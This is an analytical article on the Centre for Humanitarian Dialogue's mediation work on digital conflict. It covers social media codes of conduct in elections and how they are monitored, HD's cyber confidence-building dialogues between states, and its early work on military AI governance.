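# The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's work on social media, cyber operations and AI in conflict

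## What the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue is and how its digital work began

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) is a private Swiss foundation in Geneva that mediates in armed conflicts. It was established in 1999 and answers to its own board rather than to a government or an intergovernmental body. Its staff carry messages between warring parties, host talks and advise other mediators, mostly out of public view. Since 2020 it has also run a programme on what it calls digital conflict, which now covers social media, cyber operations, artificial intelligence and outer space.

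HD had 64 active projects in more than 40 countries and a workforce of 348, according to *Mitigating War, Pursuing Peace*, its annual report for 2025. A third of the projects dealt with relations between states and another third mainly with conflicts inside one country. The rest dealt with local disputes or issues that cross regions, such as organised crime and climate change.

HD is funded by donations from governments, the European Union and private donors. They gave about CHF 50 million in 2023, CHF 47.2 million in 2024, according to *HD's impact in 2024* (2025), and CHF 46.1 million in 2025. Donors tie most of the money to particular projects. A smaller group of governments, including Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, gives core funding that HD can spend where it sees an opportunity. Digital work took 8% of operating expenditure in 2025, or less than CHF 4 million, compared with 20% for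 the Middle East and North Africa.

### Private diplomacy and its three tracks

HD calls its method private diplomacy, meaning mediation between conflict parties or states by an organisation that is not a government or an intergovernmental body. HD argued in its *Annual Report 2020* (2021) that a private body can react quickly, take measured risks and reach people whom official diplomats cannot. But a private mediator has no aid budget, sanctions or troops to bargain with, and it can work only as long as each side trusts it.

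HD sometimes mediates directly. It also runs broader dialogues that complement a formal peace process, advises single parties on how to move away from violence, and lends expertise and logistics to other mediators. Its charter requires it to put the peace process first, which HD takes to mean that it never competes with a lead mediator. HD's private status gives its staff little protection. Russian authorities arrested Laurent Vinatier, an HD staff member, in Moscow in the summer of 2024 and held him until the first weeks of 2026.

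Diplomats classify talks into tracks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials or the recognised leaders of the warring sides. When war spread in Ethiopia's Tigray region, HD approached the former Nigerian president Olusegun Obasanjo to start a Track 1 mediation between the government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front, according to HD's *Annual Report 2021* (2022). Obasanjo then became the African Union's envoy, and HD continued to arrange access to the Front. The African Union brokered a ceasefire in November 2022.

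Track 1.5 talks bring together officials and outside experts. HD held such talks in August 2022, when security experts, policymakers, and serving and former military officers from China and the United States took part in a dialogue and simulation exercise on crises at sea. Further meetings followed despite a freeze in official contacts, according to HD's *Annual Report 2022* (2023).

Track II talks exclude serving officials. HD used them for a draft code of conduct on military AI, which academics and former officials from China, the United States, Europe and Latin America discussed over two years. HD wanted the participants to set aside their governments' public positions and look for common ground. People who hold no office can do that more easily than diplomats, but they cannot commit a government to anything, so a Track II text has an effect only if someone in power acts on it.

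### Why mediators took up digital technology

Mediators worried that social media could incite violence and harm peace talks. In its report on 2020, HD pointed to Myanmar and Syria, where social media had fuelled violence, and added that conflict parties were also using it, less conspicuously, to undermine fragile peace processes. swisspeace, a Swiss peace research institute, noted that social media also makes it easy for someone at the talks to publish what the parties had meant to keep confidential.

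The other worry was cyber operations. Attacks on health facilities during the pandemic drew attention to how weakly states were keeping to the 11 voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace that they had agreed at the United Nations. HD was most concerned that states would misread cyber operations. A state that finds an intruder in its networks may not know who sent it or why, and may respond to an attack that nobody intended. In a speech to mediators in Istanbul in October 2019, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also warned that cyber weapons intensify ordinary military operations. He listed online hate speech, artificial intelligence and misinformation campaigns among the challenges for mediation, as Digital Watch reported in *Digital technologies can support mediation, confirmed UN Secretary-General* (2019).

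The people who took up digital conflict thought peace agreements had seldom dealt with it. "As a field, mediation has not kept pace with the digital age," said Maude Morrison, then HD's social media adviser, in *HD bolsters digital conflict programme with launch of experts group* (2021). She argued that an agreement that ignores the online side of a conflict solves only part of it. She gave no count of agreements with digital clauses, so the claim that few deal with digital conflict rests on practitioners' judgement.

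Such a clause might contain a statement of principle. Conciliation Resources, a British peacebuilding organisation, describes statements in which the parties promise to respect international humanitarian law in their cyber operations, or recognise internet access as part of the right to information. These statements need not name any specific action or provide for anyone to check compliance. HD faced the problem of monitoring early on. In 2021, it asked its advisers who would have the legitimacy to monitor a social media agreement if mediators managed to broker one.

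A more hopeful motive was also that digital tools let mediators consult far more people than fit in a conference room and help them sift what those people write online. Swisspeace observed that many mediators remained sceptical because the misuse of technology in conflict had been much clearer than its benefits. In the early years, the use of technology in mediation was grouped together with efforts to mediate over how technology was used.

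### From a toolkit to a programme, 2018 to 2022

HD's digital work began with the tools mediators themselves use. On 13 March 2018 it launched the CyberMediation Initiative in Geneva with the UN Department of Political Affairs, swisspeace, researchers from Harvard University and DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats in internet policy. The Regional Cooperation Council's *CyberMediation* (2018), a notice for the launch, lists four themes: the impact of new technologies on mediation, social media, data, and artificial intelligence "including text mining", so AI was included as something that might help mediators read. The initiative later became the CyberMediation Network, a loose community of practice. The United Nations lists HD among its members, along with the Carter Center, the CyberPeace Institute and others.

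Three months after the launch, on 18 June 2018, Guterres met his advisory board on mediation in Helsinki and asked the UN's Mediation Support Unit and HD to write a toolkit on digital technologies in mediation. The two teams surveyed mediation experts, held consultations and focus groups, and read the available literature. That December, HD published its own paper, *Peacemaking and new technologies* (2018), by Jenny, Greenberg and colleagues. In its summary of the paper, HD said that little had been written about the effects of digital technology on mediation.

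The UN department and HD then published the toolkit, *Digital Technologies and Mediation in Armed Conflict* (2019), in March 2019, with input from DiploFoundation and swisspeace. The UN announced it on 1 April in a *Note to Correspondents* (2019), which lists the four areas it covers: conflict analysis, engagement with the parties, inclusivity and strategic communications. All four are part of a mediator's ordinary job. Negotiating with the parties over their own online activity came later.

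HD took that step in 2020, when it says it began bringing governments, technologists and communities together on digital conflict. The pandemic prompted the move. With travel impossible, HD used Facebook to spread health information in conflict areas, and by its own count more than 5 million people saw it. HD then set out how mediators might use social media in peace processes to find ways of approaching a party, build public support for talks and hold the dialogue itself, and how they might negotiate with the parties about their conduct online. It immediately tried negotiating about online conduct, with a code of conduct around local elections in Indonesia.

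The cyber work, by contrast, dealt with states and aimed to develop confidence-building measures (CBMs), practical steps such as naming contact persons that lower the risk of states misreading each other. HD reported that in 2020 it had convened a regional group of states on threats to critical communications infrastructure and was running several bilateral tracks.

By April 2021 HD was describing a programme with two parts, social media and cyber. The social media part gained a group of twelve experts, funded by the European Union, which was to meet every quarter, give technical advice and support pilot projects. Its members came from the UN and from research groups that track online manipulation, such as Citizen Lab and the Stanford Internet Observatory. One had worked on Facebook's strategic response team.

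Another member was Helena Puig Larrauri, co-founder of Build Up, an organisation that works on technology and peacebuilding. A year later Build Up and HD published a second toolkit, again with EU money. It is narrower than the 2019 toolkit and covers only social media analysis. HD explained in *New toolkit offers social media insights to conflict mediators* (2022) that the guide helps mediators find out how particular groups talk about an issue online and who the key influencers in a conflict are. It also covers the resources the analysis needs and the limits of what it can reveal, with case studies from Sudan, Ukraine and Yemen, among others.

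### How AI entered the programme

HD worked on military AI before its digital programme did. The two-year consultation on the draft code ended in 2021, so it must have begun around 2019. In its report on 2021, HD described the code in the chapter on Asia, as part of its work on tensions between China and the United States. The report's Digital Conflict page covers social media and cyber but does not mention AI.

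A year later, in its report on 2022, HD included steps to reduce the risks of AI in military systems among its digital activities, although it still listed the working group that followed up the code under mediation between states. An earlier version of HD's programme page covers only social media and cyber. That version must date from mid-2022 or later, because it describes a citizens' forum held in Bosnia and Herzegovina in the summer of 2022. AI therefore probably became a formal part of the programme between mid-2022 and the publication of the annual report in 2023. By the report on 2024, the heading of the directorate's section included "cyber, social media and AI".

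This sequence matters when judging whether the social media and cyber work helped make the AI dialogues possible. The three areas now share a directorate, but the first AI talks grew out of HD's contacts with Chinese and American security experts, before the three were given a common label.

HD took up outer space last. It was exploring interest in talks in 2023, according to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024), and launched a separate programme in 2025 after consulting the main space powers. HD now lists four programmes. The social media programme negotiates limits on online conduct and talks to the platforms. The cyber programme runs dialogues between states in the Middle East, Asia and the Balkans. The AI programme covers both civilian and military uses, and the outer space programme aims to keep armed conflict from starting in orbit or spreading there.

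### How HD counts results

HD reported 55 results for 2025. Few of them were peace agreements, because HD also counts the steps that may lead to one.

| Type of result, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Interim declarations or commitments | 17 |
| Peace agreements or conflict management settlements | 11 |
| Rapprochements and trust-building | 11 |
| Agreements on violence reduction or humanitarian access | 9 |
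| New channels of communication | 4 |
| Mandates or consent to mediate | 2 |
| First contact with conflict actors | 1 |

Nine of the 11 peace agreements were local, one was national and one was between states. Counting smaller steps is reasonable, because mediation can go on for years without a settlement and a first meeting may make one possible. But the total counts a new telephone line between two ministries the same as the end of a war. The total fell from 74 in 2024 to 55, and without a full list outsiders can't tell whether HD had a worse year or a different mix of results. HD also doesn't divide the total by programme, so the share that came from digital work is unknown.

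The figures are also HD's own. HD says its global statistics for 2024 rely on internal reporting to its Mediation Support and Policy Directorate. Its description of its monitoring system in 2020 included peer reviews and "independent verification of peacemaking results", but did not name a verifier. Figures published elsewhere may not be independent either. The Paris Peace Forum's *Negotiating Digital Peace* (2023) credits HD with six social media agreements, but a European Commission service presented that entry on HD's behalf, and the EU was already one of the programme's funders.

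Confidentiality removes much more from HD's reports, which omit progress entirely if publicity could harm a process or the setting is too volatile. HD's account of the cyber talks in 2020 names no participating states, though its report on 2024 identifies China and India. Some activities are also documented by outside sources. *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (2024), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, confirms that HD ran one-day forecasting exercises before four of the regional consultations that led up to the 2024 summit on military AI. Governments hosted those consultations and a public summit followed, but there is no comparable outside record of a bilateral channel known only to HD and the two states that use it.

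## Agreements on social media conduct: drafting, monitoring and results

Most of HD's social media agreements cover election campaigns, and the signatories may be parties, candidates, communities or influencers. These agreements are the easiest part of HD's digital work to check, because the signing is usually public and HD publishes some of the texts.

### From mapping to signature

Mediators start by identifying the platforms people use, the parties and influencers active there, and the posts or tactics that make the conflict worse. ReliefWeb's *Social Media Codes of Conduct*, a note for mediators, separates content, such as a hateful post, from behaviour, such as a coordinated effort to manipulate a debate. A code drafted without this analysis may be too vague to be useful. The analysis may also show that existing rules deal with the problem, or that one side controls nearly all the digital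 tools and so has little reason to bargain.

HD then consults the parties and has to give them a reason to sign. In *Mediating in the digital age*, written with HD, Build Up and the research group DFRLab, Ramali warned that conflict parties may not see their online conduct as part of the conflict. One suggestion was to offer a code of conduct early in peace talks to build confidence. In an election the incentive is probably simpler, because a party that signs looks responsible and its rivals accept the same limits.

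Joint drafting comes next. In Kosovo, HD and a local organisation, Democracy for Development (D4D), held a roundtable on 9 July 2025 where parties, regulators, journalists and civil society groups revised a draft, according to D4D's *Code of Conduct for the Responsible Use of social media* (2025). The signing followed in September. HD prefers to have witnesses at signings, and in Thailand they included diplomats, religious leaders, the press and the platforms.

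After the signing, a monitoring body checks whether the signatories keep to the agreement. HD, Build Up and the UN's Mediation Support Unit worked through this stage with mediators and ceasefire specialists in a tabletop exercise in January 2024, and published the results in *Monitoring of Social Media Provisions in Peace Agreements* (2024). The monitors first agree definitions with the parties, choose platforms and find out what data they can get. They then narrow a broad category such as "hate speech" to something they can search for, such as ten particular terms used by four particular accounts. Finally, they grade each incident by its seriousness and choose a response. The parties might settle a small incident jointly, while a serious one goes to senior politicians. Monitors can also report a post to the platform if it breaks the platform's rules.

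### Two ways to write a code

Conciliation Resources' *Including digital technologies in peace agreements* sorts digital clauses into principles, which are general statements; practices, which ban or encourage specific conduct; and processes, which set up mechanisms such as a committee that meets regularly and reports. Monitors need practice clauses to know what to look for and process clauses to know how to respond. Many early agreements had neither in usable form. In South Sudan's 2017 ceasefire, for example, the parties promised not to use social media to foment ethnic hatred, but the clause did not define the term.

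Kaduna, a Nigerian state with a record of election violence, had a separate code for the 2023 elections. The *Code of Conduct for Responsible Social Media in Kaduna State* opens with principles, including respect for privacy and for political criticism. It then lists separate duties for party leaders, candidates and influencers. All three groups promise not to threaten, harass or spread disinformation, to use only genuine accounts, and to wait for the electoral commission to verify results before sharing them. Party leaders must also condemn violations by their own candidates. Candidates must educate their supporters and speak out against bloggers whose threats or insults could lead to violence. Influencers must discourage candidates from making personal attacks and set up a forum to share advice. The process clause makes HD responsible for creating a body of non-partisan people who know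 the state to monitor all three groups from October until after the inauguration in May 2023.

The Thai text is an annex to a national election code. It is organised by type of conduct and lists eight harmful behaviours, including disinformation, harmful influence operations, identity-based discrimination, incitement to violence and doxing (publishing someone's private details to harm them). The ban covers parties, candidates and supporters, and the parties also promise not to leave such behaviour "unaddressed". The annex bans networks of coordinated accounts that spread harmful content "with malicious and manipulative intent". This clause is more precise than most, but monitors can only infer intent from what they can see, such as a hundred accounts posting the same sentence within a minute.

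HD argues that attaching the text to an existing code gave it more political legitimacy than a separate agreement would have had. Conciliation Resources similarly says that separate agreements allow more detail but are easier to sideline. The Kaduna code is clearer about who must do what, so an influencer there can't claim that the rules were meant for politicians.

Sources give different dates for the Thai annex and the Kaduna code. The 2024 brief dates the annex to 17 April 2023, but *Parties buck EC poll pact* (Bangprapa, 2023), Global Voices' *Thai political parties sign election code of conduct* (2023) and HD's own account all date the signing to 29 March, which is almost certainly right. HD and Bangprapa count 30 signatory parties, while Thai PBS World's *36 of Thailand's political parties sign campaign ethics code* gives 36. Global Voices reported that 31 attended. The brief dates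 the Kaduna code to 25 November 2023, months after Nigeria had voted. The correct year is probably 2022, although monitoring under the undated code was expected to begin in October.

Two important Thai parties, Palang Pracharath and United Thai Nation, did not sign the agreement and sent nobody to the ceremony. Both were close to the generals who had run the country since the 2014 coup. Palang Pracharath's deputy leader told Bangprapa that signing might break a law against letting outsiders influence a party. HD says every major party took part in the consultations, so these two may have helped draft the text.

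### A false story on a proxy account

Suppose a party has signed a code against disinformation. A week before the vote, a fan page with no formal tie to the party posts that the party's main rival will abolish state pensions. Several hundred smaller accounts repost the story within an hour. The party's candidates then ask on their official pages why the rival won't be honest about pensions.

A monitor who follows only official accounts sees the candidates' question but records no violation, because the question contains no false statement. The fan page is a proxy account, meaning that it serves a party's interests without officially belonging to it. The monitor's sample excludes the page and all the reposts.

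A monitor with a wider sample would find the false story and might show from identical wording and timing that the accounts had acted together. Proving that the party ordered it is much harder, because the party can reply that enthusiastic supporters acted on their own, which will sometimes be true. Sinpeng (2024), writing on social media and collective action in Thailand's 2023 election, describes a grandmother, "Too" Hongthong, who became an unlikely icon of the campaign.

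Getting the parties to agree to wider monitoring is also harder. A party may have to answer for accounts it says it doesn't control. The monitoring also lets outsiders map the party's informal network, possibly including its rivals, since the monitoring body described in the 2024 brief is expected to include the signatories of the peace agreement. HD and its co-authors concede that getting consent could be difficult, and think a narrow focus on serious incidents tied directly to the signatories is likely to be more workable. Conciliation Resources also advises starting with official accounts. But narrow monitoring of this kind is the easiest for a party to evade.

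### What monitors found in Thailand

HD chose the wider approach in Thailand. After the signing, it helped set up the Digital Election Analytical Lab (DEAL), a multidisciplinary group that used manual and automated methods to monitor more than 65,000 accounts and 5.56 million posts. DEAL deliberately included proxy accounts and their networks. HD calls this its most sophisticated monitoring to date.

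DEAL found that the major parties relied heavily on proxy accounts and online canvassers. Spreading disinformation through proxy accounts rather than official ones let the parties avoid direct accountability. Operators coordinated across platforms to make some narratives look more popular than they were, and they ran accounts with invented personas. They also used slang, coded words and deliberate typing errors, which seemed to get posts past automated moderation. Disinformation intensified after the vote, while the country waited for a new government, and was used to fuel legal challenges against opponents.

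Rocket Media Lab, a Thai data company, separately counted at least 70 cases of misinformation between election day, 14 May, and 22 August 2023, according to Rappler's *Misinformation, disinformation surrounded Thailand 2023 election*. About 24 of them targeted Move Forward, the party that won the election. Because the count starts on election day, it can't show whether misinformation increased after the vote, and the evidence for an increase comes from DEAL.

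HD nevertheless claims that the annex reduced the intensity of disinformation campaigns and influence operations during the elections. It cites "independent research" but does not name the research or give a figure. It also says the monitoring findings suggest that the annex helped reduce misuse of social media, but the findings it lists don't show that. The heavy use of proxy accounts could also mean that parties kept their official pages clean and moved the disinformation elsewhere.

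To support HD's claim, a study would need to compare similar measurements with and without the annex. The other known research on the election does not do this. *Online Campaign Narratives in Thailand's 2023 General Election* (2024) uses more than 2,500 posts by major parties to study what they campaigned on. The Asia Centre's report, which Global Democracy Coalition's *State-Sponsored Online Disinformation* summarises, came out before the vote and could only predict problems. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, found that state-sponsored disinformation proliferated ahead of the election. This makes a large reduction less plausible, but without a baseline it doesn't rule out a small one.

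Researchers could test the agreement's effect by comparing accounts close to the signatories with accounts close to the two absent parties, Palang Pracharath and United Thai Nation, before and after 29 March. HD reports no such comparison, and it would be imperfect because parties that refuse to sign may differ from signatories in other ways.

Any fall in disinformation could also have had other causes. The Thai government had strict rules on online campaigning, and the Election Commission was very active against false stories in both 2019 and 2023, according to Fulcrum's *From Likes to Lies*. Days after the signing, the commission announced an "e-war room" with the digital ministry to monitor the campaign online, VietnamPlus' *Thailand* reported. Some of the people behind the attacks were not party members, so a code between parties could not bind them. Amnesty International's *Thailand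 authorities must end malicious smear campaigns and cyberattacks on civil society* describes leaked documents in which a state "Cyber Team" targeted activists and political opponents during the election period.

So HD has not shown that the annex reduced harm. It has better evidence that a monitoring group can track proxy accounts on a large scale. HD says DEAL's methods have since inspired work on the Maldives' 2023 presidential election and Indonesia's 2024 general election.

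### Agreements elsewhere

In 2021, HD brokered a social media accord in Plateau State, Nigeria, between communities rather than parties. Youth representatives of the Bache, Fulani and Irigwe signed it on 19 July after three months of dialogue among 36 delegates, according to *HD brokers landmark social media peace agreement in central Nigeria* (2021). The accord set up a body to monitor posts, hold regular meetings and contact the platforms about violations. At the ceremony, an Irigwe delegate said the programme had already "drastically reduced" violent content, though HD published no measurement of this.

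Daily Trust's *Fulani, Irigwe, Bache youths sign social media peace agreement* reported the state governor's representative as saying that new attacks in Bassa, the area concerned, would defeat the agreement's purpose. New attacks came within weeks. ACLED's *Regional Overview Africa* (2021) describes attacks by Fulani militia and reprisals by Irigwe militia that killed scores of civilians and led to a curfew in Bassa and two neighbouring areas. *Plateau Attacks* (Nanlong, 2021) put the toll at 70 dead and 30,000 displaced. The young signatories may still have kept their promises online, but a social media agreement would have struggled to prevent these attacks, because armed men with older grievances can attack a village without being provoked by a rumour on Facebook.

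In Bosnia and Herzegovina, ordinary citizens wrote a charter at a four-day forum before the October 2022 elections. HD (2022) chose the 50 participants by stratified random sampling to reflect the country's regions and social groups. In the charter, they asked politicians to avoid trolls, bots and fake profiles and to be open about who paid for their advertising. The selection method gave the charter a claim to represent the public, but no party had agreed to it, and HD still had to promote it to the politicians whose behaviour it addressed.

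In Liberia, student groups, party youth leaders and social media outlets signed a new pledge on good online conduct after a three-day symposium, and an independent body was to monitor it from July 2023 until February 2024, according to *Liberia youth leaders, social media platforms pledge good online conduct* (2023). FrontPage Africa reported that at a separate HD workshop, parties including the ruling Coalition for Democratic Change reaffirmed the rules on campaign language in the Farmington Declaration, an existing agreement between them. HD therefore did not have to negotiate a new text with the parties.

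Indonesia followed its 2020 code for local elections with a joint commitment dated 10 January 2024, which was binding only until the electoral commission announced the winners. In Kyrgyzstan, 39 parties signed a code. Libya's 2025 charter covers the media.

Kosovo has adopted such codes most often. In the 2021 code for local elections, parties promised to use official accounts, avoid fictitious ones and disclose their spending on social media advertising. The 2025 code added a promise not to use coordinated networks of accounts to simulate support, and media outlets and civil society groups also signed it. Monitoring was to run from two weeks before the campaign until two weeks after the vote. In *HD Secures Code of Conduct for Responsible Social Media Use* (2025), HD calls the 2025 code its eighth such agreement worldwide and its second with D4D. D4D also counts a 2024 code for the national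 election campaign, so the two organisations evidently define a joint agreement differently.

### Working with the platforms

Social media companies don't sign these agreements, but they can remove posts or accounts, and they hold the data that monitors need. HD and Meta, which owns Facebook, have tried out "trusted partner" links that let HD's monitoring bodies report dangerous content directly. HD says its Thai findings made technology companies more aware of the loopholes campaigners were exploiting, but it doesn't name a company that changed its rules as a result.

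An article in Conciliation Resources' *Still Time to Talk* (2024) argues that mediators should ask for more than the removal of individual posts. Engineers could treat a harmful post as a bug and work out why their system promoted it. For example, the ranking system may be giving too much weight to the time people spend on a post. If a small group is flooding the platform instead, the company can cap how often each user repeats an action.

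The 2024 brief is more cautious about working with platforms. They can act quickly and might restore a party's restricted accounts to encourage it to cooperate. But their interests differ from those of a peace process, and a monitoring body that works too closely with one company may no longer look neutral. Election authorities can also work with the companies directly. Before Thailand's election of February 2026, the Election Commission worked with Meta, Google and TikTok and held a training session with Meta for party leaders, according to The Nation's *EC teams up with Meta, Google, TikTok to police Election 2026* (2026).

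### Objections to voluntary codes

One fair criticism of voluntary codes is that a party loses little by breaking them. The Kaduna signatories wanted a body to "enforce" their standards but specified no penalty, and HD mentions no action against any party in its account of the Thai annex, despite DEAL's findings. In the 2024 brief, HD and its co-authors admit that social media clauses have had limited effectiveness. They blame unclear aims, undefined plans for implementation, open questions about enforcement, and weak links to the monitoring of the wider agreement.

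They reply that punishment may be the wrong aim. A monitoring body can act as a "watchdog" that exposes violations, or as a "guide dog" that helps the parties resolve them. Strict exposure may deter cheating, but it could also wreck a peace process over a comparatively minor post. Solving problems privately keeps the parties involved, though the public may think nothing is happening. The guide-dog approach makes sense for a careless candidate who will delete a post when asked. It is much weaker against proxy accounts, because a party must first admit it has some influence over them.

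Some practitioners doubt that peace agreements should cover social media, because online violations could discredit the rest of the deal. Mediators can limit that risk by putting the social media rules in a separate text, but the parties may then neglect them.

The other main objection is that codes may chill legitimate speech. This is a serious concern in Thailand, where a court sentenced an activist to 42 years in prison, later reduced to 28, for Facebook posts "defaming" the monarchy, according to Freedom House. There, a promise to act against false or harmful content may discourage criticism that ought to be protected. The drafters partly addressed this. Digital rights groups contributed to the Thai annex, and the Kaduna and Liberian texts expressly protect political criticism. A voluntary code also creates no new crime. Yet the Thai annex extends to supporters who never signed it, and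 the Bosnian charter tells politicians not to use "insulting words", which could cover much ordinary campaigning. Narrower definitions would protect more speech and give monitors something they can check.

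## Cyber dialogues between states

States keep most of their cyber operations secret, whereas the monitors HD helped to set up in Thailand could read the posts they were judging. HD's cyber work therefore focuses more on giving governments a way to contact each other before suspicion leads to retaliation than on catching violations.

### A blackout with nobody to call

Suppose the power fails across half a country. Engineers find malicious software in the grid's control systems, and parts of the code resemble tools that analysts have linked to a neighbouring state. The two governments have been threatening each other for weeks. Ministers want to know whether hospitals will lose power next and the army wants permission to strike back, but nobody has a phone number for an official across the border who could help.

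A contact list gives them that number. Conciliation Resources' *Confidence building measures* describes a procedure in which the affected state's contact notifies a counterpart in the suspected state and asks for steps to stop the activity. The contact can also ask other countries for help restoring power. Listing both a technical and a diplomatic contact for each state is useful. The technical contact can check whether a suspicious server is really in the country, and the diplomatic contact can assure a foreign ministry that the enquiry isn't an ultimatum.

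A shared incident format makes the first message more useful. Without one, the caller may report "an attack on our grid", and the other side may hear only an accusation. An agreed form would include the time of the failure, the affected systems, the technical traces and the deadline for a reply. Engineers on both sides could then start checking the same facts.

A crisis channel connects people who can make decisions, such as two states' security advisers. They can promise each other that the army will stay in its barracks, which an engineer who can switch off a server can't do. That promise may keep both sides from acting on a guess for a day. The channel needs a backup that doesn't depend on the public telephone network, because the blackout may have taken that down too.

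None of these measures would show who caused the blackout. Pleil (2025), in *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, explains why this is hard to establish. An attacker can frame someone else by reusing another group's code or leaving foreign-language text in the software. A government can hire outsiders and deny involvement. Software planted for spying can also look much like software planted for sabotage. Inspectors cannot count malware as they count missiles, because anyone can copy it in seconds, and a state that opened its networks to inspectors would expose its own weaknesses. States have therefore adopted cyber CBMs without any system for verifying them.

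There is little evidence so far that a mistake of this kind leads to war. The UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs, in *Addressing the Malicious Use of Information and Communications Technologies in Mediation Processes* (2024), notes that cyber attacks had not yet destroyed critical infrastructure to any serious extent during armed conflicts. Attackers cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2016, but such effects tend to be brief because operators can often go back to manual controls. Pleil adds that no false-flag operation has caused a conflict to escalate. The best argument for contact lists is probably that they require very few resources compared with the damage from the mistake they might prevent.

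### What states have agreed at the United Nations

HD's dialogues draw on 11 norms of responsible state behaviour, which a UN group of government experts set out in 2015 and the General Assembly then endorsed. Under three of the norms, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack its emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. Under the other eight, they should cooperate on security, weigh all relevant information before blaming anyone, help fight cybercrime and terrorism, respect human rights online, protect their own critical infrastructure, answer requests for help, keep supply chains secure and report software vulnerabilities responsibly.

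In the blackout, the norm on territory lets the victim ask its neighbour to stop an attack that passes through the neighbour's networks, without first proving that the neighbour launched it. But the norms aren't binding, so a state that did launch the attack can promise to investigate and then do nothing.

A working group open to every UN member met from 2021 to 2025 and agreed on more practical steps. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) lists eight global confidence-building measures (CBMs). The first four, adopted in 2023, are to nominate contacts for a global directory, keep holding consultations, share documents such as national strategies, and develop and practise CBMs together. In 2024 the group added exchanges on building capacity, regular training, sharing good practice on critical infrastructure, and cooperation with private companies. Of the eight, only the directory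 produces much that outsiders can count.

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) opened the directory in May 2024 with contacts from 92 states. By mid-2025 about 120 states had joined, with roughly 300 contacts, according to Pleil. To use the directory, a state phones or emails another state's listed contact, describes the incident, says how urgent it is and proposes a channel for further messages. The contact either answers at once or promises to investigate and estimates when they will reply. The two states then talk directly, because the directory carries no sensitive messages.

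Tests suggest that the list isn't yet reliable. In June and December 2024, UNODA asked all the contacts to confirm receipt of a message, within 24 hours according to Dominioni or 48 according to Pleil. Only 60 to 70% did. UN staff circulated a sample template for the shared incident format in 2025, but states had not agreed on one when the working group ended.

States were wary of intrusive measures, and proposals for a mandatory template, openness about cyber capabilities and a council to attribute attacks failed to win broad support. Some delegations objected to any use of the directory to pass political judgement on another state. The working group concluded by consensus in July 2025. Its permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, was to start work in 2026. It inherited the directory, with instructions to keep testing it and to run regular simulations.

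The working group's chair had proposed that "technical experts" take part in the new body's groups on incident management and conflict prevention. On 19 February 2025, HD asked the chair to delete the word "technical", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Dedicated stakeholder session* (2025). HD wanted the change because it regards confidence-building as diplomatic and even political work.

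On 3 July 2025, HD joined seven other organisations and six individual experts in a statement on access, ICT4Peace's *Joint civil society statement at Chairʼs informal dialogue on July 3, 2025* (2025). They objected mainly that a single state could veto the accreditation of an organisation without formal consultative status at the UN. They backed a plan by Canada and Chile, supported by 40 states, to let a majority vote settle such disputes as a last resort, and they wanted any objecting state to give specific reasons. HD has its own interest in the issue, because a body that mediates between rivals may displease either of them.

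### HD's dialogues

Two governments may have each other's contact details but not trust each other enough to use them. HD told the UN working group on 4 December 2024 that private mediators cannot replace formal diplomacy but can informally explore which initiatives make sense (Digital Watch, *Dedicated stakeholder session*, 2024). HD described running workshops and tabletop exercises with unofficial participants while shuttling between the authorities on each side. It added that the work needs leaders' attention, which can be hard to get.

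The Middle East Cyber Diplomacy Initiative is the broadest of these dialogues, with 11 member countries that the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) doesn't name. In its reporting for 2024, HD said participating states had nominated technical and diplomatic focal points for a platform where they share information and discuss subjects such as the protection of critical infrastructure. The design is much like that of the UN directory, but the group is small enough for the contacts to get to know each other. None of the six organisations in Pleil's survey of cyber confidence-building measures is specifically Middle Eastern, so the initiative may fill a gap.

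The UN has confirmed that the initiative met regularly. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, sent a video message to its eighth meeting on 20 February 2024, according to UNODA's *HR Nakamitsu’s video message to the 8th meeting* (2024). That year HD staff helped propose a workshop for the UN's Internet Governance Forum, where they planned to demonstrate the communication platforms that cyber diplomats use. In the proposal, IGF's *Cyber diplomacy, peace and development in the Middle East* (2024), they wrote that national regulations that keep companies and civil society out of cyber diplomacy are an obstacle. Excluding companies would matter a good deal in a blackout, because a private company may be running the grid.

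HD doesn't mention the initiative by name in its report for 2025, although it says it was working on crisis channels in the Middle East. The report ends before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, so it doesn't show whether the platform survived the war or was used during it. HD hasn't said whether Iran or Israel is one of the 11. If neither is, the platform could still help their neighbours but would do little about the cyber conflict between Iran and Israel.

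China and India have a smaller and more political arrangement. Both are active in the UN debate. Dominioni counts 20 Chinese interventions on CBMs between 2021 and 2025, more than any other delegation, and 14 Indian ones. HD brought together senior cyber experts from the two countries, and in 2024 they set up a joint study group to recommend CBMs. The group has since delivered its recommendations, which HD described as "under higher level review" in its report on 2025. HD does not give their content or name the reviewers.

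Rival powers have made such bilateral deals before. The UN department cites a 2013 agreement that set up links between Russia and the United States at the technical, military and presidential levels. In 2015 China and the United States promised timely answers to each other's requests for information about malicious cyber activity. The Chinese and Indian experts have only made recommendations, which their governments can still reject.

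In September 2023, HD ran a tabletop exercise in Skopje to test how people in the Western Balkans would handle a crisis. It was part of a meeting of more than 60 people from government, business, universities and civil society in Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia. They worked through an abstract scenario of a major incident that put pressure on both technicians and policymakers. ORF America, a think tank that co-hosted the meeting, reported that informal networks between technicians can work well for smaller problems, but that a serious incident requires diplomatic contact, preferably between people who already trust each other. Participants also saw a need for crisis plans that assign responsibilities in advance and for backup means of communication, from low-tech to high-tech.

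These lessons closely fit the blackout, and they come from the host rather than from HD. The subject was also of practical concern, since a large cyber attack had hit Albania in July 2022. The exercise produced advice, but ORF America reports no agreement between the six governments to act on it.

HD's firmest result came in 2025, when states in a regional dialogue agreed on a framework for protecting critical infrastructure and on guidelines for national assessments to protect global navigation satellite systems such as GPS. Ships and aircraft use these systems to find their position, and many power grids and telephone networks use them to keep exact time. HD doesn't name the region or the states. The word "national" suggests that each government examines its own systems and decides what to share, which would avoid the kind of intrusive checks that states resisted at the UN. Without the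 text, outsiders can't tell whether a state that finds a weakness must warn its neighbours.

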